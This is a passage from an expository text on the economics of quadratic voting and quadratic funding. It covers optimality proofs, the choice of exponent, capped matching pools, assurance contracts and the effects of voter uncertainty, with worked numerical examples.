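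Without the adjustment, the constant is a little more than twice as large. The draft's figures give a similar number. If the ban's supporters have values spread evenly up to $10,000, averaging $5,000, the most intense supporter values the ban at 10.4 times the average voter's loss from it. Expected inefficiency is then about 1% among 1,001 people and 0.01% among 100,001. Because the stakes are guesses, these percentages are a more reliable guide to how inefficiency falls with population than to its level in California.

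Lalley and Weyl describe Weyl's bounds as essentially vacuous below about 50 people under reasonable assumptions, so Weyl also computed equilibria directly for a variety of distributions. At moderate sizes, the large-population formulas typically overstated inefficiency by a factor of two to three. None of the computed small-population examples had an expected inefficiency above 4%, and most were far lower, while majority voting was often highly inefficient. These results are encouraging for small groups, but they cover only the distributions Weyl tried. VCG, by contrast, is exactly efficient at any size when everyone reports truthfully.

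### More than two options

Eguia and colleagues, who first circulated their work as "Quadratic voting with multiple alternatives", let each person buy votes for or against every alternative and charge the square of the number bought on each. A lottery then picks the winner, with better odds for alternatives that have higher vote totals.

Suppose five residents must choose between a playground, a garden and leaving a lot empty. Three residents value the options, in that order, at $30, $15 and $0, and the other two at $0, $45 and $15. The garden is worth $135 in total, the playground $90 and the empty lot $30, but the playground would win an ordinary vote by three to two. If all three options seem equally likely to win, each person supports those they value above their own average and opposes those below it. Assume everyone buys one vote for every $10 between an option's value to them and that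 average.

| | Playground | Garden | Empty lot | Cost to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from each of the three | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | $4.50 |
| Votes from each of the two | −2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | $10.50 |
| Total from all five | 0.5 | 5 | −5.5 | |

The vote totals rank the options in the same order as their total values, and the differences in votes are proportional to the differences in value. The garden gets 4.5 more votes than the playground because it is worth $45 more. In a group this small, the lottery could still pick the playground.

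Eguia and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium, the probability of choosing the efficient alternative approaches 1 as the group grows. Each person's payment approaches zero, so nobody has to spend more than they can afford. The lottery also changes the role of extremists, because every additional vote shifts the odds a little, however large the lead. Ordinary voters therefore have a reason to buy votes even if nobody is likely to overturn the result.

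## How quadratic funding works and the proof that it is optimal

Under quadratic funding, people give money to projects they value and a sponsor tops up the gifts. In the formula that Buterin and colleagues propose, a project with n donors who give c₁ to cₙ dollars receives a total of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100, and the project receives 100 squared, or $10,000. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives 10 squared, or $100. The table shows how the same $100 in gifts attracts more from the sponsor as the number of donors rises.

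| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Project receives | Sponsor's top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gift of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| 25 gifts of $4 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 100 gifts of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The square root of a gift corresponds to the number of votes in quadratic voting. A donor who wants to add twice as much to the sum of square roots must give four times as much money.

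### The top-up as a sum over pairs of donors

Suppose three people give $1, $4 and $9 to a playground. The square roots are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and 6 squared is 36, so the playground receives $36. The gifts account for $14 of this and the top-up for $22.

Buterin, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, draws the total as a square. Here each side is 6 units long and has segments of 1, 2 and 3 units, one for each donor. Lines drawn across from these segments cut the square into nine pieces. The three pieces on the diagonal are squares with areas of 1, 4 and 9, which are the gifts themselves. The other six are rectangles, two for each pair of donors, and together they make up the top-up: 2 × (1 × 2) + 2 × (1 × 3) + 2 × (2 × 3) = 22. In general,

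top-up = the sum, over every pair of donors i and j, of 2 × √cᵢ × √cⱼ

Buterin interprets the term for each pair of contributors as a reward for helping someone else. When two people give to the same project, each pays for something that benefits the other.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. If a hundred donors give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2 to the top-up, for a total of $9,900. Pasquini (2020) points out in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that each new donor therefore costs the sponsor more than the one before. A 101st donor of $1 pairs with each of the other hundred and adds $200.

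Pasquini also shows that equal gifts need a larger top-up than unequal ones to reach the same total. Three gifts of $4 bring the playground $36, just as gifts of $1, $4 and $9 do, but the sponsor pays $24 instead of $22. With n equal gifts, the sponsor pays 1 − 1/n of the total, or 99% for 100 donors.

### The proof

Write S for the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². If donor i gives slightly more, the total rises at the rate

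dF/dcᵢ = 2S × 1/(2√cᵢ) = S/√cᵢ

For the playground, S is 6, so the total rises by $6 per extra dollar from the person who gave $1, $3 from the person who gave $4, and $2 from the person who gave $9. These rates apply only to small increases, because the rate falls as a gift grows.

Let Vᵢ(F) be the value of F dollars of funding to donor i, and Vᵢ′(F) her marginal benefit. She takes the other gifts as given and chooses her own to maximise Vᵢ(F) − cᵢ. She stops when the last dollar she gives brings her exactly one dollar of benefit:

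Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1

Rearranging gives

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S

Each donor's marginal benefit therefore equals her share of the sum of the square roots. These shares must add up to 1, so adding the equation over all donors gives

V₁′(F) + V₂′(F) + … + Vₙ′(F) = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)/S = 1

This is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good. If the three donors' best gifts to the playground are $1, $4 and $9, then one more dollar of funding is worth 1/6 of a dollar to the first donor, 1/3 to the second and 1/2 to the third. These values add up to one dollar, which is what the extra dollar of funding costs.

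A fixed match multiplies every gift by the same ratio, but the quadratic formula gives each donor a different one. A donor who receives a sixth of the marginal benefit gets a ratio of six to one, so she is willing to give until another dollar would bring the group as a whole no net gain. The ratio also rises without limit as a gift approaches zero, so once anyone else has given, everyone who benefits from the project gains by giving at least a little, not only those with the highest marginal benefit.

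The equation also determines the size of each gift. Because S = √F, donor i gives (Vᵢ′(F))² × F. A donor with 10% of the marginal benefit pays 1% of the project's funding, and one with 20% pays 4%. Freitas and Maldonado (2022), in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, use these amounts to prove that an efficient equilibrium exists. They start from the efficient level of funding, compute each donor's gift, and check that the gifts produce that level and that no donor wants to change theirs.

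### A worked equilibrium

Suppose 100 people each value F dollars of funding at 2√F dollars. One more dollar is worth 1/√F to each of them and 100/√F to all of them together. Funding is efficient when that combined value equals one dollar, which happens at $10,000.

Under voluntary giving, people stop giving when 1/√F equals 1, so the project raises $1 in total. Under quadratic funding, each donor's marginal benefit, 1/√F, must equal √cᵢ/S. Since √F = S, √cᵢ must be 1, so everyone gives $1 and the project receives $10,000.

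Nobody gains by giving a different amount. A donor who withholds her dollar cuts the total to 99², or $9,801. Her benefit falls from $200 to $198, so she loses $2 to save $1. If she gives $4 instead, the total rises to 101², or $10,201, and she gains $2 of benefit for an extra $3.

The same calculation works when people's values differ. The next table uses the earlier example of the ten neighbours and their street lighting, for which the efficient budget was $10,000 regardless of how the benefit was divided among them.

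| How the benefit is spread | Each person's gift | Sum of square roots | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten value lighting at 20√F | $100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| Eight at 10√F, two at 60√F | $25 from the eight, $900 from the two | 100 | $10,000 |
| Eight at 24√F, two at 4√F | $144 from the eight, $4 from the two | 100 | $10,000 |

Voluntary giving fell far short of this budget in all three cases, and majority voting produced it only in the first. In the second row, the two neighbours who value the lighting six times as much as the others give 36 times as much, as they would pay 36 times as much under quadratic voting. In every row, the neighbours' gifts total between $1,000 and $2,000, so the sponsor supplies at least $8,000 of the $10,000.

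### What the proof assumes

The proof requires donors to be selfish, caring only about their own benefit and money. If they also value what their neighbours get from a project, they give more, and the formula counts the neighbours' benefit twice. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that funding then exceeds the efficient amount. Donors must also ignore the cost of the top-up, which is more plausible when a philanthropist pays for it than when their own taxes do.

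The proof assumes that the value of one project does not depend on how much money another receives. Two footbridges at the same river crossing would violate this assumption, because the second is worth little once the first exists. The proof also assumes that each donor is a separate person acting alone.

The model also assumes that a project harms nobody. Suppose the 100 people in the worked example have ten neighbours who each lose 2√F dollars from the same project. The efficient amount is now $8,100, but the project still receives $10,000 because the neighbours cannot register their losses. Buterin and colleagues consider letting people pay to subtract from the sum of the square roots. Each neighbour would then pay $1, and the project would receive the efficient amount, (100 − 10)² = $8,100. They think these payments could help deter fraud, but warn that people could use them to defund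 speech they dislike.

The proof requires benefits to be concave, meaning that each further dollar of funding is worth less than the one before. The proof identifies a level of funding at which one more dollar is worth exactly a dollar to the group, and concavity ensures that no other level does better.

Even with concave benefits, people may fail to start giving. Suppose ten people each value F dollars of funding at 50 × ln(1 + F/100) dollars. The first dollar is worth 50 cents to each of them and $5 to the group. The efficient amount is $400, which they reach if each gives $4. If nobody else gives, a person's gift attracts no top-up and each dollar brings the giver only 50 cents of benefit, so everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues describe the efficient equilibrium as the only one, but this is not true when the first dollar of funding is worth less than a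 dollar to every individual. The equilibrium with no giving is fragile, because if nine people give just one cent each, the tenth person's best gift is about 72 cents.

The most demanding assumption is that donors know one another's values, though the organiser does not. Quadratic funding has an equilibrium that is exactly efficient for a group of any size, but only if each donor can predict what the others will give. By contrast, Lalley and Weyl's theorem on quadratic voting requires voters to know only the distribution of values, but guarantees efficiency only in the limit as the number of voters grows.

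A donor needs this information to know how much her gift will add. In an example from *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* (Freitas, 2023), 1,000 people each donate $1 and the project receives $1 million. If one of them gives $2 instead, the project receives over $800 more. Freitas doubts that people would make such calculations and expects many to give what they like and hope for a good match. Buterin and colleagues suggest showing donors each project's running total and a calculator for the effect of a larger gift.

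Freitas and Maldonado show that in most cases the results of Buterin and colleagues rely heavily on complete information, although Buterin and colleagues state that they do not. The worked example is an exception because its benefits are proportional to √F. A donor's benefit is then 2S, twice the sum of the square roots of everyone's gifts, so her own gift adds 2√cᵢ whatever the others give. Her best gift is therefore $1 even if she knows nothing about the other donors.

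### Why the exponent is 2

Buterin and colleagues also derive the formula from an intuition about free-riding. Many people would accept a tax increase to pay for a public good if everyone else paid too, but would not contribute alone. A funding rule could remove this difference by making each person's gift count as if the others also gave.

Suppose a gift of c counts as some amount h(c), and the project's funding is some function g of the total H = h(c₁) + … + h(cₙ). If donor j accounts for 1% of H, one more dollar from her should raise funding by $100, just as a tax would raise $100 for every dollar she paid if her share of it were 1%. In general, the requirement is

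g′(H) × h′(cⱼ) = H/h(cⱼ)

which rearranges to

g′(H)/H = 1/(h(cⱼ) × h′(cⱼ))

The left side depends on everyone's gifts and the right side on only one person's, so they can be equal for all possible gifts only if both always equal the same constant, k. If a project without gifts receives nothing, the left side gives g(H) = kH²/2 and the right side gives h(c) = √(2c/k). Combining these cancels k and gives the quadratic funding formula.

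Buterin and colleagues describe a donor who increases her contribution by 1% and raises the project's total as if every donor had done the same. By the equation, when 100 people give $1 each, one more cent from one of them adds about $1 to the project, the same as an unmatched cent from all 100.

A family of similar formulas shows what happens with other exponents. Replace the square root with the power 1/β, and the square with the power β:

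F = (c₁^(1/β) + c₂^(1/β) + … + cₙ^(1/β))^β

With β = 1 this is voluntary giving, and with β = 2 it is quadratic funding. The table applies it to the 100 people who each value funding at 2√F.

| β | Each person gives | Project receives | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cent on average | $1 | $199 |
| 1.5 | 10 cents | $100 | $1,900 |
| 2 | $1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2.5 | $10 | $1,000,000 | −$800,000 |

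Freitas and Maldonado state that, for this family, if everyone gives something, exponents below 2 lead to underfunding, exponents above 2 lead to overfunding, and only 2 gives the efficient amount. An exponent below 2 attracts too little matching money to offset free-riding. With an exponent above 2, the sponsor pays nearly all of the project's cost, so people keep giving after the project has stopped being worth that cost.

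Underfunding is also uneven across projects when the exponent β is between 1 and 2. Donors stop giving when their marginal benefits, each raised to the power 1/(β − 1), add up to 1. With β = 1.5, that power is 2, so they stop when the squares of their marginal benefits add up to 1. If a project has two equal beneficiaries, donations stop when another dollar would be worth $1.41 to them together. With 100 equal beneficiaries, donations stop when another dollar would be worth $10 to the group. Projects that help many people a little are therefore the most underfunded. In the same way, an exponent below 2 in the price of votes favours voters with large stakes over those with small ones.

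Buterin and colleagues did not prove that the quadratic formula is the only efficient one. In voting, other pricing rules work nearly as well in very large populations, and they think this result probably extends to funding. But the result holds when the distribution of values stays fixed as the population grows, and they doubt that this is the relevant case for public goods.

### Splitting, merging and single donors

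If everyone doubles their gift, the project's funding also doubles. It therefore makes no difference whether people give in dollars or euros. A group also gains nothing by splitting its project in two and dividing its gifts between the halves. If 100 people give 50 cents apiece to each half of a park, each half receives $5,000. The total is $10,000, the same as if each person had given $1 to the whole park.

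Splitting a funding round into shorter ones changes the total paid only if people give at different times. If the 100 residents each give $1 every month, twelve monthly rounds pay out $120,000, the same as one yearly round in which each gives $12. But if half the residents give $1 in January and the other half give $1 in February, two monthly rounds pay $2,500 each, while a single round covering both months would pay $10,000.

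Splitting the people has the same effect as splitting the months. If the 100 residents divide into two groups of 50 with separate parks, each park receives $2,500, so the two groups get half the total they would have received as one. Buterin and colleagues see this as a useful deterrent to fragmentation, though people who want different things may still do better with separate projects.

A project with a single donor receives no top-up, so nobody acting alone can use the sponsor's money to buy something for themselves. A project with one dominant donor receives a relatively small top-up. If one person gives $10,000 and another gives $1, the project receives 101², or $10,201, of which the sponsor adds $200.

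### Projects that need a minimum sum

Some projects are worth nothing until they are fully funded, which violates the assumption of concave benefits. Suppose a bridge costs $10,000, would be worth $200 to each of 100 residents, and is useless if only half built. If each resident gives $1, the project receives exactly $10,000, and nobody wants to withhold their dollar because the total would fall to $9,801 and they would lose the bridge. But if nobody else gives, one resident would have to pay the whole $10,000, so everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

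Buterin and colleagues suggest solving this with an assurance contract, which Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt proposed in 1983. People pledge money during a fixed period and can withdraw their pledges. The organiser collects the money only if the pledges are enough to pay for the project. Residents can then pledge $1 for the bridge without losing it if the bridge isn't funded. Alternatively, people could state in advance how much they would give at each level of support from others, and a computer could find a set of gifts consistent with all these statements.

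The organiser can also pay people to pledge. Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) proposes paying a bonus to those who pledged if the project fails to reach its target. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good is worth $100 to someone who would pay $80 towards it. He gains $20 if his pledge completes the funding and gets the bonus if too few others pledge, so he does better by pledging in either case. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that such bonuses worked in laboratory experiments by Tabarrok, Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

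Tabarrok intended the contract to fund public goods without a sponsor's top-up, but Buterin and colleagues doubt that it can. They argue that it relies on benefits jumping at a single level of funding, and that if benefits rise smoothly, however steeply, underfunding can be arbitrarily severe. They therefore recommend the bonus only as an addition to quadratic funding, to help people start giving. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* adds that such contracts are unlikely to raise large sums when organisers cannot identify many people who value the project above some minimum.

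Quadratic funding can pay for a bridge that costs more than it is worth, even with assurance contracts. Suppose the same $10,000 bridge is worth only $50 to each of the 100 residents, or $5,000 in total. If they all pledge $1, each would rather pay the dollar than lose the bridge, so nobody withdraws. The residents gain $4,900 after subtracting their pledges, and the sponsor pays the remaining $9,900 of the cost.

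## What changes when the matching money is limited

Under quadratic funding, the sponsor usually pays most of what a project receives, and the amount the sponsor pays grows much faster than the number of donors. If N people each give $1 to a project, it receives N² dollars, of which the sponsor pays N² − N. The sponsor pays $90 if there are 10 donors and $999,000 if there are 1,000.

The bill also depends on how much donors' choices overlap. Pasquini shows that the bill is largest when everyone divides their money among the projects in the same proportions. If each person backs a different project, the sponsor owes nothing. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* concludes that the mechanism lets someone who already has the money learn people's preferences, but is a poor way to raise the money.

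### When taxes pay the bill

The proof that quadratic funding is efficient assumes that donors ignore the cost of the top-up. Suppose instead that a government pays for the top-up with taxes and that donors consider their own share of the tax. Let λᵢ be the cost to person i of one more dollar of top-up, and let Λ be the sum of λᵢ over everyone. If taxpayers fund the whole top-up and the tax wastes nothing, Λ is 1.

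With S again standing for the sum of the square roots of the gifts, a donor now stops giving when

(Vᵢ′(F) − λᵢ) × S/√cᵢ = 1 − λᵢ

The left side is what her last dollar brings her after tax. The right side is slightly less than 1 because her gift replaces a little tax money. Dividing by S/√cᵢ and adding over everyone gives, when each person pays only a tiny share of the tax,

V₁′(F) + V₂′(F) + … + Vₙ′(F) ≈ 1 + Λ

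When Λ is 1, people therefore stop giving while another dollar is still worth $2 to the group, because they count the cost of that dollar twice, once through their gifts and once through their taxes.

In the earlier example, 100 people each valued F dollars of funding at 2√F dollars, and the efficient amount was $10,000. If they split the tax equally and take it into account when they give, each gives about 25 cents instead of $1, and the project receives about $2,500. The net benefit is about $7,500, compared with $10,000 at the efficient level and $199 under voluntary giving. Buterin and colleagues note that giving each donated dollar more influence would correct the shortfall, but warn that doing so to the extreme would invite manipulation.

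### Payments that subtract

The sum in this result covers all taxpayers, including those who get nothing from the project. The latter would like to reduce its funding, but can do so only if the organiser accepts negative contributions, which subtract from the sum of square roots.

Suppose the 100 beneficiaries live in a city of 10,000 people who share the tax equally. Without negative contributions, the other 9,900 residents can only abstain. The beneficiaries pay 1% of the tax, so they contribute almost as much as they would if they ignored the tax, and the project receives about $9,800. With negative contributions, each of the 9,900 would gain by spending about 0.0025 cents against the project, and together they would cut its funding to about $2,500. Buterin and colleagues expect that most people won't bother to make such tiny payments.

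They conclude that taxes lead to underfunding mainly because of negative contributions. This is true of projects that serve a small part of the population, but when every taxpayer benefits, as in the group of 100, the shortfall occurs without any negative contributions. A city that does not allow negative contributions would therefore fund neighbourhood projects almost efficiently and citywide projects much less well.

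Negative contributions still let people harmed by a project register their losses. But the formula that Buterin and colleagues give adds up the square roots of the supporters' contributions, subtracts the same sum for opponents, and squares the result. If the opponents' sum is larger by 10, the square is still 100, and the project would receive $100. The organiser therefore has to set funding to zero whenever the opponents' sum is larger.

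### When a sponsor has a budget

Donors are less likely to worry about the bill when a philanthropist pays it, but even a rich philanthropist has a limit. Buterin and colleagues propose capital-constrained quadratic funding, which gives weight α, between 0 and 1, to the quadratic formula and the remaining weight to plain unmatched gifts:

F = α × S² + (1 − α) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The project keeps all its gifts and gets a fraction α of the top-up that the full formula would pay. One more dollar from donor i adds αS/√cᵢ + 1 − α dollars. This is never less than $1, so nobody does better by giving outside the scheme. She stops giving when

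Vᵢ′(F) × (αS/√cᵢ + 1 − α) = 1

In a large group, S is many times any one person's √cᵢ. If the ratio is large enough, the 1 − α term has little effect, and Vᵢ′(F) is approximately √cᵢ/(αS). The donors' marginal benefits then add up to about 1/α.

With α at 0.1, donors should therefore stop when another dollar is worth about $10 to the group. The 100 people in the example stop when it is worth $9.17. The project then has $119, of which the sponsor has paid $108. Funding can fall short by a larger factor than 1/α, which applies only to the marginal benefit. Here, $119 is about a hundredth of the efficient $10,000. The net benefit is about $2,060, ten times what voluntary giving achieves.

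A low enough α keeps the cost within any budget. But *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* points out that the sponsor cannot calculate the α that would use up the budget exactly, because it depends on how much the donors value the projects, which only they know. In the example, an α of 0.31 costs the sponsor about $1,000. If everyone valued the project twice as much, the same α would cost about $4,000, and if they valued it half as much, about $250. A cautious sponsor would have to choose a low α and probably leave money unspent.

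### Spreading the shortfall evenly

A budget too small to fund every project efficiently does the most good when the marginal benefit of a dollar is the same in every project. If another dollar is worth $3 in one project and $2 in another, moving a dollar from the second to the first gains $1. Under capital-constrained quadratic funding, the marginal benefit is about 1/α for every project, so Buterin and colleagues describe the allocation as approximately optimal. They compare it to a result in tax theory that, under certain conditions, a government should distort the consumption of all goods equally.

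The approximation is good only when a project has many more than 1/α donors. The table shows where giving stops for groups of different sizes when α is 0.1 and everyone in a group gives the same amount.

| Number of donors | Value of another dollar to the group | Sponsor's share of the funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.82 | 9% |
| 10 | $5.26 | 47% |
| 100 | $9.17 | 91% |
| 1,000 | $9.91 | 99% |

Small groups end up much better funded than large ones. Buterin and colleagues reply that the extra money for small groups comes mostly from the donors themselves, so it should not trouble the sponsor. This argument is convincing for groups of two donors but less so for groups of ten, where the sponsor pays nearly half the cost of a project in which another dollar is worth only $5.26.

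Pasquini shows that marginal benefits also differ between projects with the same number of donors, because a project with equal gifts ends up more underfunded than one that relies on a single large donor. These differences grow as matching money becomes scarcer. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that marginal benefits are only approximately equal across projects, and that they ignore how favouring some projects might attract more private gifts. They leave the conditions for exact optimality to future research.

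### Dividing a fixed pool

Most organisers fix the size of the matching pool instead of choosing α. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) describes the rule used on that platform, which funds open-source software and other public goods. The organiser calculates each project's ideal match, meaning the top-up under the full formula, then scales all the matches by the same factor so that they add up to the pool. If the ideal matches total k times the pool, each project gets 1/k of its ideal match. Pasquini points out that this is the same as capital-constrained quadratic funding with α equal to 1/k.

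Suppose the pool is $1,000 and two projects have each raised $100, one from 100 gifts of $1 and the other from four gifts of $25.

| | 100 gifts of $1 | 4 gifts of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal match | $9,900 | $300 |
| Share of the $1,000 pool | $971 | $29 |
| Total with gifts | $1,071 | $129 |

The ideal matches add up to $10,200, so k is 10.2. If one more person gives $25 to the second project, its ideal match rises to $500 and its share of the pool rises to $48. The extra $19 comes from the first project, whose match falls to $952.

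A gift to the project that already has most of the pool moves much less money. If the new donor gives $1 to the first project, that project's ideal match rises by $200, but its actual match rises by only 57 cents. If k had stayed at 10.2, the actual match would have risen by $19.61. The derivation of the 1/α result assumes that donors treat the scaling factor as fixed, which is reasonable with many projects of similar size but badly wrong here. *Some thoughts on quadratic funding* therefore treats the version in which α adjusts as a different mechanism, one that nobody had shown to be efficient.

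Scaling can also increase matches. Tor Project's *Funding distribution*, the rules for a round in May and June 2026, guarantees that the whole pool will be paid out. If the round attracted only two gifts of $1, both to the same project, the ideal match would be $2, but the project would receive the entire pool. With so few gifts, α is far above 1, and the rule can overfund projects.

Miller and colleagues report that most rounds on Gitcoin also limit how much of the pool one project can take and pass any excess to projects below the limit. The effect of the limit depends on whether it is applied before or after matches are scaled down to fit the pool. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 12* (2022) describes a round with a $1 million pool and a limit of $25,000 per project. The software first cut large matches to $25,000 and then scaled all matches down to fit the pool, which lowered the real limit to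 about $7,000. Gitcoin corrected this during the round by scaling first and applying the limit afterwards.

### Paying out only the pool

Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, proposes a variation meant to remove the remaining unevenness. The organiser keeps the gifts instead of passing them to the projects, and can add them to the pool for a later round. Each project gets a share of the current pool in proportion to its full quadratic amount, S², so donors in effect pay to influence how the sponsor's money is divided.

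Let D be the pool and T the total of the full quadratic amounts, with T larger than D. Pasquini assumes that donors know one another's values and, unlike in the earlier derivation, that they consider how a gift to one project reduces the money for the others. Adding up the donors' conditions for their best gifts to a project gives

(marginal benefit of this project to everyone) − (average marginal benefit of all projects) = T/D

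The average weights each project by its share of the pool. Since the average and T/D are the same for every project, Pasquini concludes that the marginal benefit must be too. Equal marginal benefits are the condition for the best use of a fixed budget.

These conditions cannot all hold. If every project had the same marginal benefit, each would equal the average and the left side would be zero, but the right side is greater than 1 whenever the pool is too small. A donor gains from giving to a project only if its marginal benefit to her is above her own average. Not every project can be above average, so every donor leaves out at least one, although the derivation assumes that she gives to all of them. The sum over a project's donors therefore misses the benefits to people who don't give to it.

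Suppose 80 people value only a park and ten others value only a workshop, and each person values F dollars of funding for their project at 10√F dollars. Dividing a $1,000 pool into about $985 for the park and $15 for the workshop would maximize total benefit. In equilibrium, each park supporter gives about 35 cents and each workshop supporter gives $5.66, and the projects receive $800 and $200. Another dollar would then be worth four times as much in the park as in the workshop, but the total benefit is still only about 6% below the maximum.

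The result is closer to true when there are many small projects. If each donor values only one project, the marginal benefit of a project with share w of the pool is (T/D)/(1 − w), so when no project has more than 2.5% of the pool, the marginal benefits differ by less than 3%. They would be exactly equal if donors ignored their effect on the scaling factor, but in Pasquini's derivation donors account for it.

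Pasquini acknowledges that when donors know less about one another, some could pay more than their gifts add to their project's funding. With the 100 gifts of $1 and the four gifts of $25, another $1 gift to the first project would increase its funding by only 73 cents. That donor would do better to give the dollar to the project directly.

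## What happens when people are uncertain about others or are not selfish

The proofs for quadratic voting and quadratic funding assume that voters know the distribution of values, that donors know one another's values exactly, and that both groups are selfish. Violations of these assumptions usually harm funding more than voting. A vote's outcome depends only on whether the total is above or below zero, so an error that inflates everyone's votes by the same factor doesn't affect it, but a similar error in contributions changes the amount of funding.

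### When nobody knows which side is ahead

In a large town, voters who know the distribution of values can be almost certain whether a park is worth building. Weyl studies voters who are unsure about that distribution. Some unknown quantity, such as the share of residents who want the park, determines how likely each resident is to be for or against it. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about that quantity and then learns only their own value.

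Weyl conjectures that in a large population the park almost certainly passes if the share is above some threshold and almost certainly fails if the share is below it. The vote is then nearly tied only when the share is very close to the threshold. Each resident therefore buys votes in proportion to the park's value to them multiplied by how likely they think it is that the share is that close.

Supporters and opponents of the park disagree about how likely a tie is, because each treats their own preference as weak evidence of everyone else's. Suppose the park is the favourite. An opponent reasons that support is probably a little weaker than people thought, so the contest is closer, while a supporter reasons that the park will probably win comfortably. Opponents therefore think a tie is more likely than supporters do, and buy more votes for each dollar the outcome is worth to them. This is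 known as the Bayesian underdog effect.

Suppose each resident would either gain or lose $10 from the park, and the share who gain is equally likely to be anything from 30% to 90%. The park should pass whenever that share exceeds 50%. But opponents consider a close contest more likely, so each opponent buys about 22% more votes than each supporter, enough to cancel a lead of 55% to 45%. The park therefore fails whenever support is between 50% and 55%. This happens about 8% of the time, but the gains then only slightly exceed the losses, so the expected inefficiency is 1.3%.

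The effect also limits itself, because if the bias grew so large that the favourite was likely to lose, the favourite's supporters would become the ones who expected a closer contest. The following figures come from Weyl's examples, all for large populations.

| What voters are unsure about | Inefficiency of quadratic voting | Inefficiency of majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| The average value, with normal distributions throughout | At most 2.2% | None |
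| The share of supporters, every share equally likely | At most 3% | Up to 25% |
| The share of supporters, over 100 cases with various beliefs and stakes | At most 5% | Close to 100% in the worst cases |
| Support for Proposition 8, give or take 5 percentage points | 4% | 47% |
| Support for Proposition 8, give or take 20 percentage points | 1.2% | 7% |

Majority rule performs best in the first comparison because the values are symmetric, so the median voter and the average voter want the same thing. It does worst when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. The Proposition 8 rows use the same stakes as Weyl's earlier calculations for California, where a small minority would pay far more than everyone else for its preferred outcome.

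The 5% figure is the highest loss in the examples Weyl tried, and nobody has proved that it is a limit. Weyl does not fully prove any of the paper's results, but is at least 90% confident of being able to prove the "claims" and closer to 75% confident for the "conjectures", which include the threshold. Unlike the losses in Lalley and Weyl's theorem, these losses do not disappear as the population grows, because a million residents draw the same biased conclusions as ten thousand. In all the examples, however, the loss vanishes as voters become certain about the distribution, which large polls could help them do.

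Voters can also be unsure what a proposal would do. In another of Weyl's examples, a proposal either helps everyone by the same amount or harms everyone by that amount. Each person also has an equally large private reason to support or oppose it, and receives an unreliable hint about the shared effect. Under majority rule, each person casts their one vote according to their private reason, which outweighs the hint, so the result is no better than a coin toss. Under quadratic voting, people can buy slightly more votes when the hint agrees with their private reason and slightly fewer when it does not. In a large population, the private reasons largely cancel out, while the small adjustments add up and decide the result. Weyl derives this from a conjectured equilibrium, and only for one special case.

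### When donors do not know one another's values

Freitas and Maldonado study quadratic funding when each donor knows her own preferences but only the probabilities of what others prefer. They call the mechanism efficient only if the project receives the right amount for every possible combination of preferences.

Quadratic funding always fails this test if the project may or may not be worth funding. Suppose the first dollar spent on a shared garden is worth either 40 or 80 cents to each of two neighbours. If both have the low value, the dollar is worth 80 cents in total, so the garden should get nothing. A neighbour with the low value must therefore give nothing. But if the other neighbour has the high value, the dollar is worth $1.20 in total, so the garden should get some money. The high-value neighbour is then the only donor, so her gift attracts no top-up, and her own 80 cents of benefit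 does not justify giving a dollar. She may still give in the hope that the other neighbour also has the high value, but then the size of her gift reflects that hope, not the 40 cents of benefit to the neighbour who gives nothing.

For other projects, the only question is how much to provide. Freitas and Maldonado consider donors whose marginal benefit from F dollars of funding is β/F^η. Here β measures how much the donor cares about the project. The elasticity η is the percentage by which her marginal benefit falls when funding rises by 1%. If S is again the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, her best gift c satisfies

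√c = β × S^(1 − 2η)

When η is 1/2, the exponent is zero and her best gift does not depend on what others give. When η is larger, she gives less as others give more, and when it is smaller, she gives more as they do. If everyone has the same η and at least one person's β is uncertain, quadratic funding is efficient only when η is exactly 1/2. The earlier example of 100 people who each valued funding at 2√F meets this condition. Freitas and Maldonado suggest that organisers could test whether η is 1/2 by observing whether people change their gifts in response to other people's.

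To see how much is lost at other elasticities, they simulate groups of up to 200 people, each equally likely to have a β of 1 or 2. They compare quadratic funding with a planner who knows only these odds and chooses one amount in advance. When η is 1/4, the loss under quadratic funding approaches a quarter of the planner's loss as the group grows. When η is 1, the two losses become equal. When η is 3/2, the loss under quadratic funding is nearly four times the planner's in a group of 200.

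These ratios follow from how each method responds to a surprise. Suppose the group's βs add up to 1% more than anyone expected. No donor can see this, so nobody adjusts her gift, and S is 1% higher. Funding is the square of S, so it is 2% higher. The planner's amount does not change, and the efficient amount rises by 1/η percent. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error.

| Elasticity η | Rise in the efficient amount | Error under quadratic funding | Planner's error | Ratio of losses |
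|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4% | 2% too little | 4% too little | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 2% | None | 2% too little | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% too much | 1% too little | 1 |
| 3/2 | 0.67% | 1.33% too much | 0.67% too little | 4 |

In a large group the ratio is therefore (2η − 1)². Freitas and Maldonado note that economists often use an elasticity of 1.5 for private consumption. If public goods have a similar elasticity, a sponsor who knew only the odds would do better in a large population by simply choosing an amount.

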